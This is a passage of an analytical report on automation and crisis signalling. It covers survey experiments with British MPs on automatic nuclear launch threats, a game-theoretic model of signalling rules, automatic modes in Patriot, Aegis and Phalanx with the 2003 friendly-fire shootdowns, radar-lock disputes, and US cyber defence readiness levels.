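The public does not decide whether NATO goes to war, though public opinion can make it easier or harder for a government to retreat. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research in which politicians and the public usually responded to experiments in the same way, but the two groups differ more than usual on nuclear weapons. So in October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament. About two-thirds were Labour, a slightly larger share than in the House of Commons. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both the human and the automatic threat, in random order.

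The MPs found the two threats almost equally believable. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5% if Putin decided and 39.1% if a computer did, compared with 34.3% after the vague warning. They also saw no clear difference in the risk of an accident, which they put at 26.3% and 28.2% respectively. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may trust a state to test such a system thoroughly before using it.

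Yet the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic than when Putin made an explicit threat without the computer. In a sample of 117, that is roughly ten people. The size of the effect also depends on how support is measured. On the full seven-point scale, moving from the vague warning to Putin's explicit threat shifted the average answer by 0.39 points, and adding the computer shifted it by only another 0.18. If each MP is counted simply as supporting or not supporting the attack, the computer accounts for about nine of the 13 points by which support fell between the vague warning and the automatic threat. Probably a number of MPs were mildly in favour of crossing the line, and adding the computer was enough to end their support.

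Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the odd result that the automated threat worked better without being more believable. One is that the MPs' best guess about whether the threat would be carried out was the same for Putin and the computer, but they were less sure of it for the computer. They had less to go on because the technology is new and nobody can reason or bargain with a machine as they might with Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager. Retreat does limited harm and nuclear war may do unlimited harm, so an MP who can't judge the odds may prefer to retreat.

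This explanation works only if the MPs dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Someone who cares only about the average chance of disaster should treat a confident 39% and a shaky 39% alike. Many people do dislike not knowing the odds, so the idea is reasonable, but YouGov had room for only a few questions, and none asked the MPs how sure they were.

The other explanation is that MPs who back down have to justify it to voters, and "a computer was about to launch" may be a better excuse than another threat from Putin. If this is right, the automatic threat worked by making retreat less embarrassing, without making MPs more afraid. This explanation also depends on the public finding the automatic threat more alarming, which the other two surveys suggest it would.

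### What the surveys leave open

Respondents could be certain that the system was on, because they read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare the two threats in strong forms. In a real crisis, a government is unlikely to have such proof. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an essay for the website War on the Rocks, they argue that a reasonable chance that the system is on may be enough to make an adversary consider backing down.

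Surveys in which nobody doubted that the system was on cannot show whether that is true. Simple arithmetic suggests that doubt would shrink the effect. Suppose respondents in the 2023 survey had thought there was an even chance that the system was on, and would have treated the threat as an ordinary one from Putin if it was off. The 12.3-point rise would then be about 6 points, or about 1 point if they had thought the chance was one in ten. Doubt could also have an effect of its own, if people find a possible doomsday machine more unsettling than a definite one, but nobody has measured that.

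The more serious limit is that the surveys compare one nuclear threat with another. No group read a version in which Russia owned such a system and left it off, or switched it on quietly as a precaution. The results therefore provide some evidence about how to make a threat once a leader has decided to make one, but little about whether activation by itself would look like resolve, preparation for an attack or a loss of control.

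The two versions may differ in what triggers a launch as well as in who decides. Putin's threat was about attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, but the computer would launch on detecting "a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft", with no mention of Estonia. A careful reader could conclude that an unrelated exercise might set it off. That would raise people's estimate of the risk of an accident even if they trusted computers as much as they trust Putin.

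The questions also covered only some of the possible responses. Apart from crossing the line, Schwartz and Horowitz asked the public about military action to help Estonia without missiles or strike aircraft, and their draft reports that explicit nuclear threats lowered support for that too. They describe no questions about putting forces on alert, asking Moscow what was going on or destroying the launch system, all of which a frightened government might consider. They note that some features of the scenario could have made the threats less effective, since Britain has nuclear weapons and a duty to defend Estonia, and Putin had already made threats without carrying them out. Others could have made them more effective, since Russia once built a partly automatic system and had shown in Ukraine that it would bear enormous costs. Their essay describes the changes they found as "meaningful but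 modest" and notes that large percentages of people did not change their minds.

### Fixing the signal in advance

An automatic launch system commits a state to its response. Sawada and colleagues ask what a state could gain by giving up a smaller freedom, that of choosing its own signals.

Their model has two players. A defender holds something, such as an island, that a challenger wants. The defender may be resolved, meaning that the island is worth a war to it, or unresolved, meaning that it would rather give the island up. Only the defender knows which it is, and only the challenger knows how much it wants the island. The game runs as follows:

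1. The defender announces a rule that fixes which signal it will send if it turns out to be resolved and which if it does not. The challenger sees the rule.
2. The defender learns whether it is resolved.
3. The defender sends the signal that the rule prescribes.
4. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
5. If an attack comes, the defender decides whether to fight.

The ordinary version of the game, which is close to Fearon's, has no rule, and the defender picks whatever signal suits it in step 3.

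If the challenger stays away, the defender keeps the island and the challenger gets nothing. If the challenger attacks and the defender gives way, the challenger takes the island. If they fight, each side has some probability of winning and bears the cost of the war. The signal is a sunk cost, which the defender bears whatever happens next.

Under the rule, the defender can still choose in step 5 whether to fight, whereas the computer in the surveys would already have launched. The rule only stops an unresolved government from pretending to be resolved.

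Sawada and colleagues suggest two ways to bind a government like this. One is a law that requires certain costly steps under certain conditions. Besides the DEFCON system, they cite a US federal regulation that describes mobilising the country in stages as part of deterrence, and the 1990 National Security Strategy, which called for graduated responses that would themselves signal resolve. The other is an automated system that assesses the state's resolve, matches it to an action and carries it out. Such a system might issue warnings that set off costly steps, or use up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone.

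They cite Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people see automation as a commitment. But that experiment was about a computer that would launch a nuclear weapon. The surveys did not test whether anyone would take a computer's warning as proof of what its government intends.

### A worked example

Sawada and colleagues drew one of their graphs with these values, in arbitrary units. The island is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The defender would win a war 60% of the time. War subtracts 1.5 from the defender's payoff and 0.4 from the challenger's.

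A resolved defender that fights can expect 60% of 3, less the 1.5 that the war costs:

0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3

That is better than the 0 it gets by giving way, so it fights. An unresolved defender would expect to lose by fighting, so it gives way:

0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02

The island's value to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.5. If the defender fights, the challenger has a 40% chance of winning, and the war lowers its payoff by 0.4. A challenger that is sure the defender will fight attacks only if the island is worth more than 1 to it, so 40% of possible challengers stay away. A challenger that is sure the defender will give way always attacks.

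So a defender that convinces the challenger it is resolved keeps the island 40% of the time without a fight. For an unresolved defender, which would otherwise lose the island, this is worth:

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

For a resolved defender, which would otherwise have to fight for an expected 0.3, it is worth more:

0.4 × (3 − 0.3) = 1.08

Suppose first that there is no rule. If sending a signal lowers a defender's payoff by only 0.1, an unresolved defender will send it to gain 0.32, so the signal doesn't show resolve. To be believed, a resolved defender has to give up 0.32, the point at which an unresolved defender no longer gains by copying the signal.

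Under a rule, the law or the algorithm sends the signal, so the unresolved defender cannot copy the resolved one. The two kinds of defender only have to act differently, and the least costly visible action, here the signal costing 0.1, is enough. Sawada and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a rule always leaves the defender better off on average than free choice does.

The table works out the example for a defender with a 30% chance of being resolved and for one with a 70% chance. It also includes a public threat as an alternative, which harms the defender only if the challenger attacks and the defender then backs down. Researchers call this harm an audience cost.

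| How the defender signals | Average payoff, 30% resolved | Average payoff, 70% resolved | Chance of war, 30% resolved | Chance of war, 70% resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It cannot signal | 0.17 | 0.62 | 28% | 56% |
| No rule: a resolved defender spends 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 18% | 42% |
| Rule: a resolved defender spends 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 18% | 42% |
| Rule: an unresolved defender spends 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 18% | 42% |
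| Public threat, backing down costs 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 27% | 56% |
| Public threat, backing down costs 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 18% | 42% |

The defender's best option is a public threat that would be very embarrassing to abandon, because an unresolved defender won't risk making it and a resolved one never has to back down. This is Fearon's result, and it still holds when the defender can use a rule instead. But Sawada and colleagues note that there is little evidence for such large audience costs. If the audience cost is only 0.1, unresolved defenders bluff, challengers call the bluff, and some of them face a defender who fights. With a 70% chance of being resolved, the defender then does slightly worse than if it could not signal at all. A state that can't make its threats embarrassing enough to abandon does better with a rule, which also makes war less likely.

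Large audience costs can also make war more likely. Suppose the island's maximum value to the challenger is changed to 1.5, so that two-thirds of possible challengers would stay away from a defender sure to fight, and backing down costs the defender at least 1.02. Then even an unresolved defender makes the threat and fights if the challenger attacks, because retreating would be at least as bad for it as war. The chance of war is 33% however likely the defender was to be resolved at the start. With a signalling rule it would be 10% if the defender had a 30% chance of being resolved and 23% if it had a 70% chance, because an unresolved defender could still give up the island. A computer that launches by itself is an extreme case of the same problem.

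### When doing nothing shows resolve

In the table, the best rule depends on how likely the defender is to be resolved. At a 30% chance, a resolved defender should send the signal, as one would expect. At 70%, it is better for an unresolved defender to send it.

The reason is that this lowers the average cost. Under a rule, an action means whatever the rule says it means, so the defender can attach the cost to whichever case is less common. If the defender is resolved 70% of the time and pays 0.1 when resolved, the average cost is 0.07. If it pays when unresolved instead, the average cost is 0.03. In the model, the switch comes when the defender is resolved exactly 50% of the time. Sawada and colleagues call this a "reversal of meaning", because above that point spending money shows that the defender will not fight, and doing nothing shows that it will.

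Suppose a law requires a country's government to hold a small and rather expensive exercise whenever the cabinet concludes that a disputed island is not worth a war. Most cabinets would fight for the island, so most crises pass without an exercise, and a rival who knows the law takes the lack of one as a warning. If the government did hold an exercise, the rival would learn that it could have the island without a war.

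A government would be strongly tempted to break such a law. In the example, an unresolved government that cheated under the ordinary rule by sending the 0.1 signal would gain 0.22. Under the reversed rule it would gain 0.42, because it would be taken for resolved and also save the 0.1. The reversed rule is therefore harder to keep, although it reduces the average loss from signalling.

It also requires the adversary to know the rule, since most observers would otherwise take inactivity for indifference. In November 1962 McNamara worried that Moscow would draw conclusions from any lowering of the American alert. Nothing in the Soviet leaders' experience would have led them to read a quieter Strategic Air Command as a more determined one.

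Two further omissions call for caution in applying the model. Its challenger is uncertain only about whether the defender would fight. It neither suspects that the defender is about to attack nor fears an accident, so a signal can't provoke it into striking first. A real mobilisation or alert can, and so could a rule that triggers one automatically.

The other problem is assessing resolve. Sensors can detect an incoming missile but not a cabinet's willingness to go to war over an island, so someone would have to enter that judgement. A government that lacks resolve but controls the input can then cheat without changing the algorithm. Rules such as DEFCON avoid this problem because they are based on the level of threat, which officials can at least argue about with evidence.

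### If the adversary cannot check the rule

The model depends on the challenger seeing the rule before the crisis and knowing that the defender will follow it. Without this, three of the results above disappear: the cheap signal is no longer believable, the reversal of meaning is impossible, and the defender goes back to spending 0.32.

Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the deterrence model, analyse the same problem for an online shop in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*. The shop sells two products, earns more from one, and uses an algorithm to decide which one each customer sees first. If customers understand the algorithm, its design determines what they infer from the order, so the shop can use the order to persuade them. If the algorithm is hidden, customers rely on their own guess about how it works. Changing the algorithm would then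 not affect what they infer, because they would not notice the change.

In that case several outcomes are possible. In one, which always exists, the shop puts the more profitable product first every time and customers learn nothing from the order. In some others the order carries information, but customers see a top placement as a bad sign. A military algorithm that an adversary can't inspect would pose a similar problem. The adversary would interpret the algorithm's warnings based on its own beliefs about what the software does, and an announcement about the software would not resolve its uncertainty.

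Schwartz and Horowitz write in their essay that states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automatic launch system with an adversary, who might find a weakness in it. They also see an incentive to bluff, because if people believe in automatic launch systems and respond to them, a state can claim to have one without the risk of running it. Leaders are known to dislike giving up control over big decisions, which makes the claim harder to believe.

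They suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, staking its leader's reputation on a public statement, or telling the target government privately. The adversary's own spies might also confirm it. High stakes would help, for example if the state were losing a war, and so might a dictator's known distrust of the army. Belief would also depend on whether the state had been honest in the past or been caught bluffing. All of this could persuade an adversary that a system exists, but a signalling rule also requires the adversary to know what the system does in each case and that nobody has changed it since.

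A law is easier to inspect than an algorithm because anyone can read it, but it is also easier to ignore. Sawada and colleagues have in mind countries with a strong rule of law, where officials would carry out the required steps. Even there, if officials did not act, a court is unlikely to intervene in the few days a crisis may last. An algorithm carries out its instructions immediately, though only its owner knows what they are.

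Perhaps the adversary could judge the rule by its results. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study what happens when an audience can see how often someone sends each message but not how they decide which to send. In one example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. If the buyer could watch the dealer rating the cars, the dealer would do best to pass all the good ones and three-sevenths of the bad ones, so that 60% of cars pass and half of those are good. But if the buyer sees only that 60% pass, the dealer can fail the good cars, which are worth keeping, and pass bad ones instead. The buyer realises this and so buys nothing.

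Lin and Liu also give an example in which the rule still holds. A school tells employers which students are able, and it gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. If it must keep the number of passes the same, it has no reason to swap a weak student for an able one.

A defender is more like the school. In the example above, being taken for resolved is worth 1.08 to a resolved defender and 0.32 to an unresolved one, so swapping their signals would lose more than it gained. The same is true in the model generally, because a resolved defender always gains more from keeping the challenger away. So in principle, an adversary who could count a state's signals over many crises might trust the rule without seeing the code.

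In practice, there are too few crises to check how often a state signals resolve. The United States raised its nuclear readiness three times between 1962 and 1973. If a rule should signal resolve in 70% of crises, an honest state would do so in three consecutive crises about 34% of the time, so an adversary who saw three such signals in a row could not rule out that the state always cheats. An unresolved government in a crisis also has little reason to care how its signals will look in a statistical analysis twenty years later.

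Cheap signals are also easy to miss. The CIA could identify hardly any Soviet reaction to the cheap American test of October 1969, for example. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary may misread actions that are too similar to each other, but leave this for later work.

Sawada and colleagues also leave open what happens if the government can sometimes override the algorithm. The example gives a rough idea. Take a defender with a 30% chance of being resolved, under the rule that a resolved defender spends 0.1. Suppose that an unresolved government manages to send that signal anyway in one crisis out of five. In 100 crises there would be 30 honest signals and 14 false ones:

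30 / (30 + 14) ≈ 68%

A challenger that sees the signal now thinks the defender is 68% likely to fight. It will attack if it values the island at more than about 0.46, whereas before it had to value the island at more than 1. The signal now deters about 18% of possible challengers, down from 40%. The unresolved government still gains by cheating, though much less than before, and most of the loss falls on the resolved government, which has obeyed the rule throughout.

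## Air and ship defences in automatic mode

Defences that fire automatically are real and common, unlike the imaginary launch computer in the British surveys. About 40 militaries have deployed weapons with such modes since the early 1980s, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. In 2003, American Patriot missiles mistakenly shot down a British aircraft and an American one. The inquiries that followed give the best public record of what happens when a crew hands over the decision to fire to the system.

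### What the operator does

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A battery has one large radar, several truck-mounted launchers and a small crew at screens in a van. The software sorts the objects the radar detects into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise any launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

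*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on air defence as an Army psychologist. A contractor's engineer told him that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s defence meant to stop Soviet warheads at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, whereas Patriot operates in crowded airspace. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but it came to rely on the mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

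Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers and on some allied ships, is more flexible. Its crew writes rules in advance that tell the computer what to do about a target with a certain speed, height or direction. Depending on the setting, sailors carry out each step themselves, approve a shot that the computer has prepared, or, in the setting called "auto-special", let the ship fire at anything that fits the rule. A rule can cover only fast, low objects from one direction, so a ship can be in automatic mode against missiles while its crew still decides whether to fire at aircraft.

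Phalanx carries its own radar, so it doesn't need the ship's other radars. Some ships link their weapons through another computer. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* explains that this computer either recommends an engagement to the operator or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the missile's radar and launches decoys.

| System | With a human in the loop | In automatic mode | Rough time available |
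| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | An operator authorises each engagement | Fires unless an operator stops it | Under 10 seconds to about a minute, on differing accounts of one 2003 engagement |
| Aegis | Sailors approve shots the computer has prepared | Fires at whatever fits a rule written beforehand | About 30 to 90 seconds against a missile skimming the sea |
| Phalanx | The gun tracks and a sailor orders it to fire | The gun searches, tracks and fires | About 5 seconds |

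Because the earth curves, a ship's radar 16 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only within about 26 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 87 seconds, and one three times as fast covers it in 29. Phalanx has a range of about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in 5 seconds. Interceptors also need time to fly out, so the crew has less time than these figures.

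### Why commanders switch up

Operators might have time to decide whether to fire at a single missile, but Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm them if they insisted on approving each shot. A commander who expects such an attack therefore has good reason to switch to automatic mode before it begins.

Leaving the defences off can also be disastrous. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby. The United States was not at war with Iraq, which called the attack a mistake. Captains hesitate to hand control to automatic systems in tense but peaceful settings like this one.

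Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare the deaths that could result from a Patriot crew's mistakes. Failing to launch could mean thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would mean fewer than ten. This makes automatic mode look sensible in a war, but in a crisis the aircraft might belong to the adversary, and the harm from a mistaken shot would then include the adversary's response.

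### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's software had labelled the plane an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

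The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) listed several contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it turned.

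The British summary also blames "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was cut off. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. A human was in the loop in the sense that the crew launched the missile, but they were approving a wrong label with little chance of checking it. The British inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, says less than 10 seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. An American investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

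Automatic mode played a more direct part in the second shootdown. After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit an F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

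This account is Hawley's. US Central Command released a much less informative summary. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command said that two batteries had mistaken the plane for a missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but it did not explain why. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. The precaution had made the mistake possible, because commanders had only partly reversed the activation and an officer under pressure forgot which part was still on.

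### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot also did what the Army wanted. A Defense Science Board summary (2005) reports that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

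Patriot units mistakenly hit friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 flights, or about once in 20,000. Those two mistakes made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the software had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. Automatic mode is therefore most accurate per engagement in the massive attack it was designed for.

Before fighting starts in a crisis, there are no incoming missiles, so any automatic shot would be a mistake. This is the main reason to worry about switching on automatic mode early, even if the software is very good.

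### What changed afterwards

Commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Air Force also barred the batteries from firing without its controllers' approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since getting approval could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. His view was never tested, because no more Iraqi missiles came.

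The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification friend or foe (IFF) and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army changed the software, taught trainees to question the system's labels, and tested a battalion-level centre where a larger team would make firing decisions. The Army was slower to change how long crews trained. Hawley's 2007 report describes tests of the new software in which crews still fired on friendly aircraft, and ten years later he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests.

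Hawley's experience left him doubtful about human supervision in general. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in on the rare occasion it is wrong. He argued that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If so, a government could truthfully tell a rival that its operators were approving every shot, and the rival would still have little reason to be reassured.

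### What an adversary can detect

Patriot and Aegis radars transmit in much the same way whether or not the software is waiting for an operator's approval to fire, so their signals do not reveal which mode the system is in. But an adversary can use aircraft, ships and satellites to detect those signals, identify the type of radar and locate it, and often determine whether it is searching the sky or tracking one object. The adversary can also see escorts closing in around a carrier or a battery moving to a new site.

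Warnings are easier to interpret, if they are received. During the 1980s the United States published notices warning pilots over the Persian Gulf to identify themselves and keep clear of its warships, or risk defensive action. A rival can learn from such a notice what will trigger a response, but not whether a sailor or a computer will decide. In July 1988 the *Vincennes* broadcast ten warnings to an Iranian airliner before shooting it down, but seven were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

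The most alarming signal is a radar lock, in which a fire-control radar follows one target closely enough to guide a weapon to it. Most military aircraft carry receivers that alert the pilot to a lock. Locking on does no damage, and crews sometimes do it in training or to frighten an intruder, but it is one of the last steps before firing. In March 2003 an American F-16 pilot whose receiver indicated a hostile radar fired at the source and hit a friendly Patriot battery.

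### Locks between neighbours

On 20 December 2018 the South Korean destroyer *Gwanggaeto the Great* was helping a North Korean fishing boat in the Sea of Japan when a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft came near. Japan said the destroyer had locked its fire-control radar on the aircraft several times. South Korea said the ship had been using a search radar to look for the boat, and that its sailors had switched on the camera attached to the fire-control radar but not the radar itself. South Korea also accused the Japanese crew of flying threateningly low, about 150 metres up and 500 metres away.

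The Japanese crew had asked by radio what the ship intended and got no answer. South Korea said the ship's crew could not make out the call. Each government published a video, and Japan also released the radar signal converted to sound. They could not agree on exchanging the underlying data, which would have exposed how their equipment worked. Although both were allies of the United States, the two governments never agreed on whether a lock had taken place.

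The Japanese and South Korean navies had already accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the navies of the Western Pacific adopted at Qingdao, China, in April 2014. The Code lists actions that a prudent commander should generally avoid because others could misinterpret them, including simulating an attack by aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radars at ships or aircraft. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies had promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. The 2014 Code is voluntary and has no procedure for settling disputes about the facts. In June 2024 the Japanese and South Korean defence ministers agreed to follow it in future but left the 2018 dispute unresolved.

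Tokyo and Beijing also gave incompatible accounts of a more dangerous encounter. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that on 6 December 2025 Chinese J-15 fighters from the carrier *Liaoning* twice directed their radars at Japanese F-15s south-east of Okinawa, the second time for about half an hour. He called this dangerous and beyond what safe flying required. China's navy said the Japanese planes had repeatedly harassed a training exercise that it had announced in advance. China's foreign ministry said using a search radar on such flights was normal. China later released a radio recording to show that it had given notice, and Koizumi replied that the message had lacked the necessary details.

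Relations were already tense after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said a month earlier that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Japan could therefore read the radar use as a deliberate threat, while China could present it as a routine precaution against aircraft that came too close. The competing accounts are hard to check because fighters use the same radar to search and to aim. The Code does not help much either, because its rule on radars is written for ship commanders.

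In both disputes the people who felt threatened held their fire. They could reasonably assume that a human on the other side still had to decide to shoot. Automatic mode removes that assumption because the software can go from tracking to firing without a pause. A pilot who believed a ship was in automatic mode would have more reason to treat a lock as an attack, as the F-16 pilot did. A ship could run every weapon in automatic mode without breaking the Code, which restricts where a crew points its radar but does not cover who decides to fire.

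### Recent mistakes and the part of automation

American and allied forces have made several similar mistakes recently, but no published inquiry has blamed an automatic mode. In February 2024 a German frigate fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea and missed (Sprenger 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). That December the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier and destroyed one.

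*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) attributes the *Gettysburg*'s mistake partly to rushed training and failing equipment. The ship's IFF and data link had been unreliable for weeks, and its crew thought all the friendly planes had landed. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. An automatic system working from the same wrong labels would probably have fired.

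In March 2026, during the war with Iran, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. Some suspected the Patriot system, and New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) asked whether its software had failed. But The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. If so, a pilot mistakenly shot down all three aircraft.

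A week later an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* that an American Patriot interceptor had probably misfired and blown up there. They considered a launch at a false radar return less likely, and had no information about the battery's mode. Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that the US Air Force lost an F-16 near the strait on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

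These cases weaken the idea that a human in the loop would prevent mistaken shots. Crews make the same identification errors as software, often because they rely on the same faulty data. Outsiders also suspected the software in Kuwait before anyone had established what had fired. An adversary that lost a plane in a crisis would have no better information at first, and more reason to assume the worst.

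### Does automatic defence escalate a crisis?

Supporters of automatic defence say that it only answers incoming fire, so a rival that does not attack has nothing to fear from it. They add that a captain who trusts the ship's defences does not need to shoot first at a suspicious aircraft, and that surviving an attack gives leaders time to decide how to respond. The *Stark* and the nine Iraqi missiles of 2003 support this view, as does the history of these weapons. They have been in service for decades, and *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) points out that they have not caused global concern, even when they were responsible for catastrophic mistakes.

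But these systems fire at whatever their software classifies as incoming fire, and in 2003 that included the Tornado, an allied plane coming in to land. Because the victims were allies, the shootdown led to an inquiry. If the same error brought down a Chinese patrol plane near Taiwan or an Iranian one in the Gulf, it would look like an attack.

Automatic defences can also shield a state that plans to strike first, and those that cover a larger area would help it more. A rival has much more reason to worry about Patriot batteries protecting airfields and command posts than about a gun that protects one ship.

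The risk of hitting the wrong target also depends on a weapon's range. Phalanx engages objects within about a mile that are heading for the ship at high speed, and few harmless objects do that. But in February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of decoy foil released by the battleship USS *Missouri* and hit the battleship. Patriot and the longer-range Aegis missiles cover airspace used by patrol aircraft and airliners, where a mistake is more likely and more provocative. Boats raise a similar problem, because a rule broad enough to catch an explosive drone boat will probably fit some fishing boats too.

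The case for automatic mode is strong for a short-range gun and weak for long-range missiles in busy airspace before any shot has been fired. A crew can reduce the danger by writing narrow rules, such as engaging only fast sea-skimming missiles, and by staying ready to stop the system. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, contrasted supervised defences with an imaginary Aegis ship set to full auto-special and abandoned by its crew off an enemy coast in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking With Paul Scharre*.

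Setting a minimum time for human decisions would not settle whether to use automatic mode. In April 2026 ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it exempted time-critical defences. A missile already within a Phalanx's range leaves only five seconds to respond. War-game designers have had players decide whether to use automatic mode by giving them a simulated carrier group with automatic defences.

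## Raised cyber defence levels and automated responses

Software that defends computer networks can, like a ship's automated gun, act before anyone approves the response. The American military has a numbered alert scale for its networks, modelled on DEFCON. An adversary can see little of what a change of level does unless it already has access to the network, as adversaries sometimes do.

### From INFOCON to CPCON

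The US military's scale of cyber defence levels began at US Strategic Command, the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska, according to Nextgov's *Cyberattacks spur new DOD warning system* (1998). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations Condition* (1999) extended it to the whole Defense Department under the name INFOCON. The original levels ran from Normal through Alpha, Bravo and Charlie to Delta, which meant a general attack. At Charlie, administrators were to consider disconnecting every network not essential to the mission. At Delta, they would move to backup systems or work by hand.

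The Joint Chiefs wanted commanders to take the political situation into account. An intrusion that did no damage might justify Normal or Alpha in peacetime but Charlie in a crisis. The American level is therefore more likely to rise in a crisis even if the adversary's hackers behave as before.

U.S. Strategic Command's *Department of Defense DoD Information Operations Condition INFOCON System Procedures* (2006) rewrote the military's scale of cyber defence levels. Planners assumed that a determined intruder would always get in, so administrators had to record each machine in a known good state, then regularly check for unauthorised changes and restore the recorded state. Raising the level mainly made them repeat this cycle more often.

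| Level | Name | Length of cycle | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Normal readiness | 180 days | Record the good state of each machine and restore it twice a year |
| 4 | Increased vigilance | 90 days | Find and investigate every unauthorised change |
| 3 | Enhanced readiness | 60 days | Restore the good state more often |
| 2 | Greater readiness | 30 days | Also reload the software on certain important servers |
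| 1 | Maximum readiness | 15 days | Restore every two weeks, and reload the operating system on key servers |

A hidden program that might survive for six months at level 5 should last about two weeks at level 1. Users would hardly notice level 4, but levels 2 and 1 could disrupt their work for short periods.

Authority to change the level for the whole department passed from the Secretary of Defense to Space Command and then to Strategic Command. Local commanders could set a higher level than the department's but not a lower one. Whoever raised the level was supposed to state the conditions for lowering it, and lowering it cancelled the extra measures.

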